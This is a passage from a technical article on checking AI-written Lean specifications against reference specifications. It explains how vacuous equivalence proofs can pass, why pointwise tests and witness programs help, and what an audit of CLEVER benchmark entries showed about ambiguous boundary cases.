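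example : ∀ f, RequireSpec f ↔ LessSpec f := fun _ =>
  ⟨fun h => absurd (h 50 80).1 (by decide),
   fun h => absurd (h 0 0) (Nat.not_lt_zero _)⟩
```

No program can meet `RequireSpec` for a balance of 50 and a withdrawal of 80, and no program can meet `LessSpec` for an empty account. Because no program can meet either specification on every input, Lean accepts a proof that the two are equivalent. They still differ for a balance of 100 and a withdrawal of 30, where `RequireSpec` requires a new balance of 70 and `LessSpec` allows anything from 0 to 99.

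This happened twice in the audit by Sosso and colleagues. Claude proved its own specification equivalent to the reference for entries 67 and 160, and in both cases neither specification could be met. The researchers suggest a pointwise statement, which compares the specifications one input at a time:

∀*f*, ∀*x*, *P*(*f*, *x*) ↔ *Q*(*f*, *x*)

`RequireSpec` and `LessSpec` fail this version, because one accepts a program that returns 0 for 100 and 30 and the other rejects it. Feng and colleagues used a similar form for VERINA. They required the preconditions to be equivalent and the postconditions to accept the same outputs for each input that meets the preconditions.

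Two specifications that are impossible in exactly the same way would still pass the pointwise test. Sosso and colleagues also suggest supplying a program and proving that it meets each specification, which covers this case. Using both tests is safer than using either alone.

An equivalence test can also reject good specifications. For the 80 CLEVER entries with a sound reference, Claude's first two runs produced at least one defensible specification for 77, but one proved equivalent to the reference for only 61. The researchers then asked Claude to write out every reasonable reading of the 105 entries that its second run had left unmatched, many of which had faulty references. Only 15 of the 290 resulting specifications matched, and the number of matched entries with a sound reference rose from 61 to 65. When two specifications differ, the reviewer knows that someone must decide what the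 English text means, but not which specification is wrong.

### Deciding what the program should do

`WithdrawSpec` passes every test in this section. For a balance of 30 and an amount of 100, it requires a refusal, whereas the original Python program returns −70. If the bank offers overdrafts, the Python program is right and `WithdrawSpec` precisely specifies the wrong behaviour. Neither Lean nor a second AI system can determine from the code which is right, because that depends on the bank's policy.

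The person who knows the policy may not read Lean. Feng and colleagues point out that tested input-output pairs also explain a formal specification to people, and a short list is enough here:

- balance 100, amount 30: new balance 70;
- balance 50, amount 50: new balance 0;
- balance 30, amount 100: refused;
- balance 0, amount 0: new balance 0.

Boundary cases deserve most of the space on such a list. Sosso and colleagues classified 142 reasons why Claude's defensible specifications differed from sound references, and 73 concerned which inputs are valid or what should happen at the edge of the valid range. One CLEVER task, for instance, requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't specify whether a single-digit month is acceptable. A person can answer that in a few seconds once someone asks.
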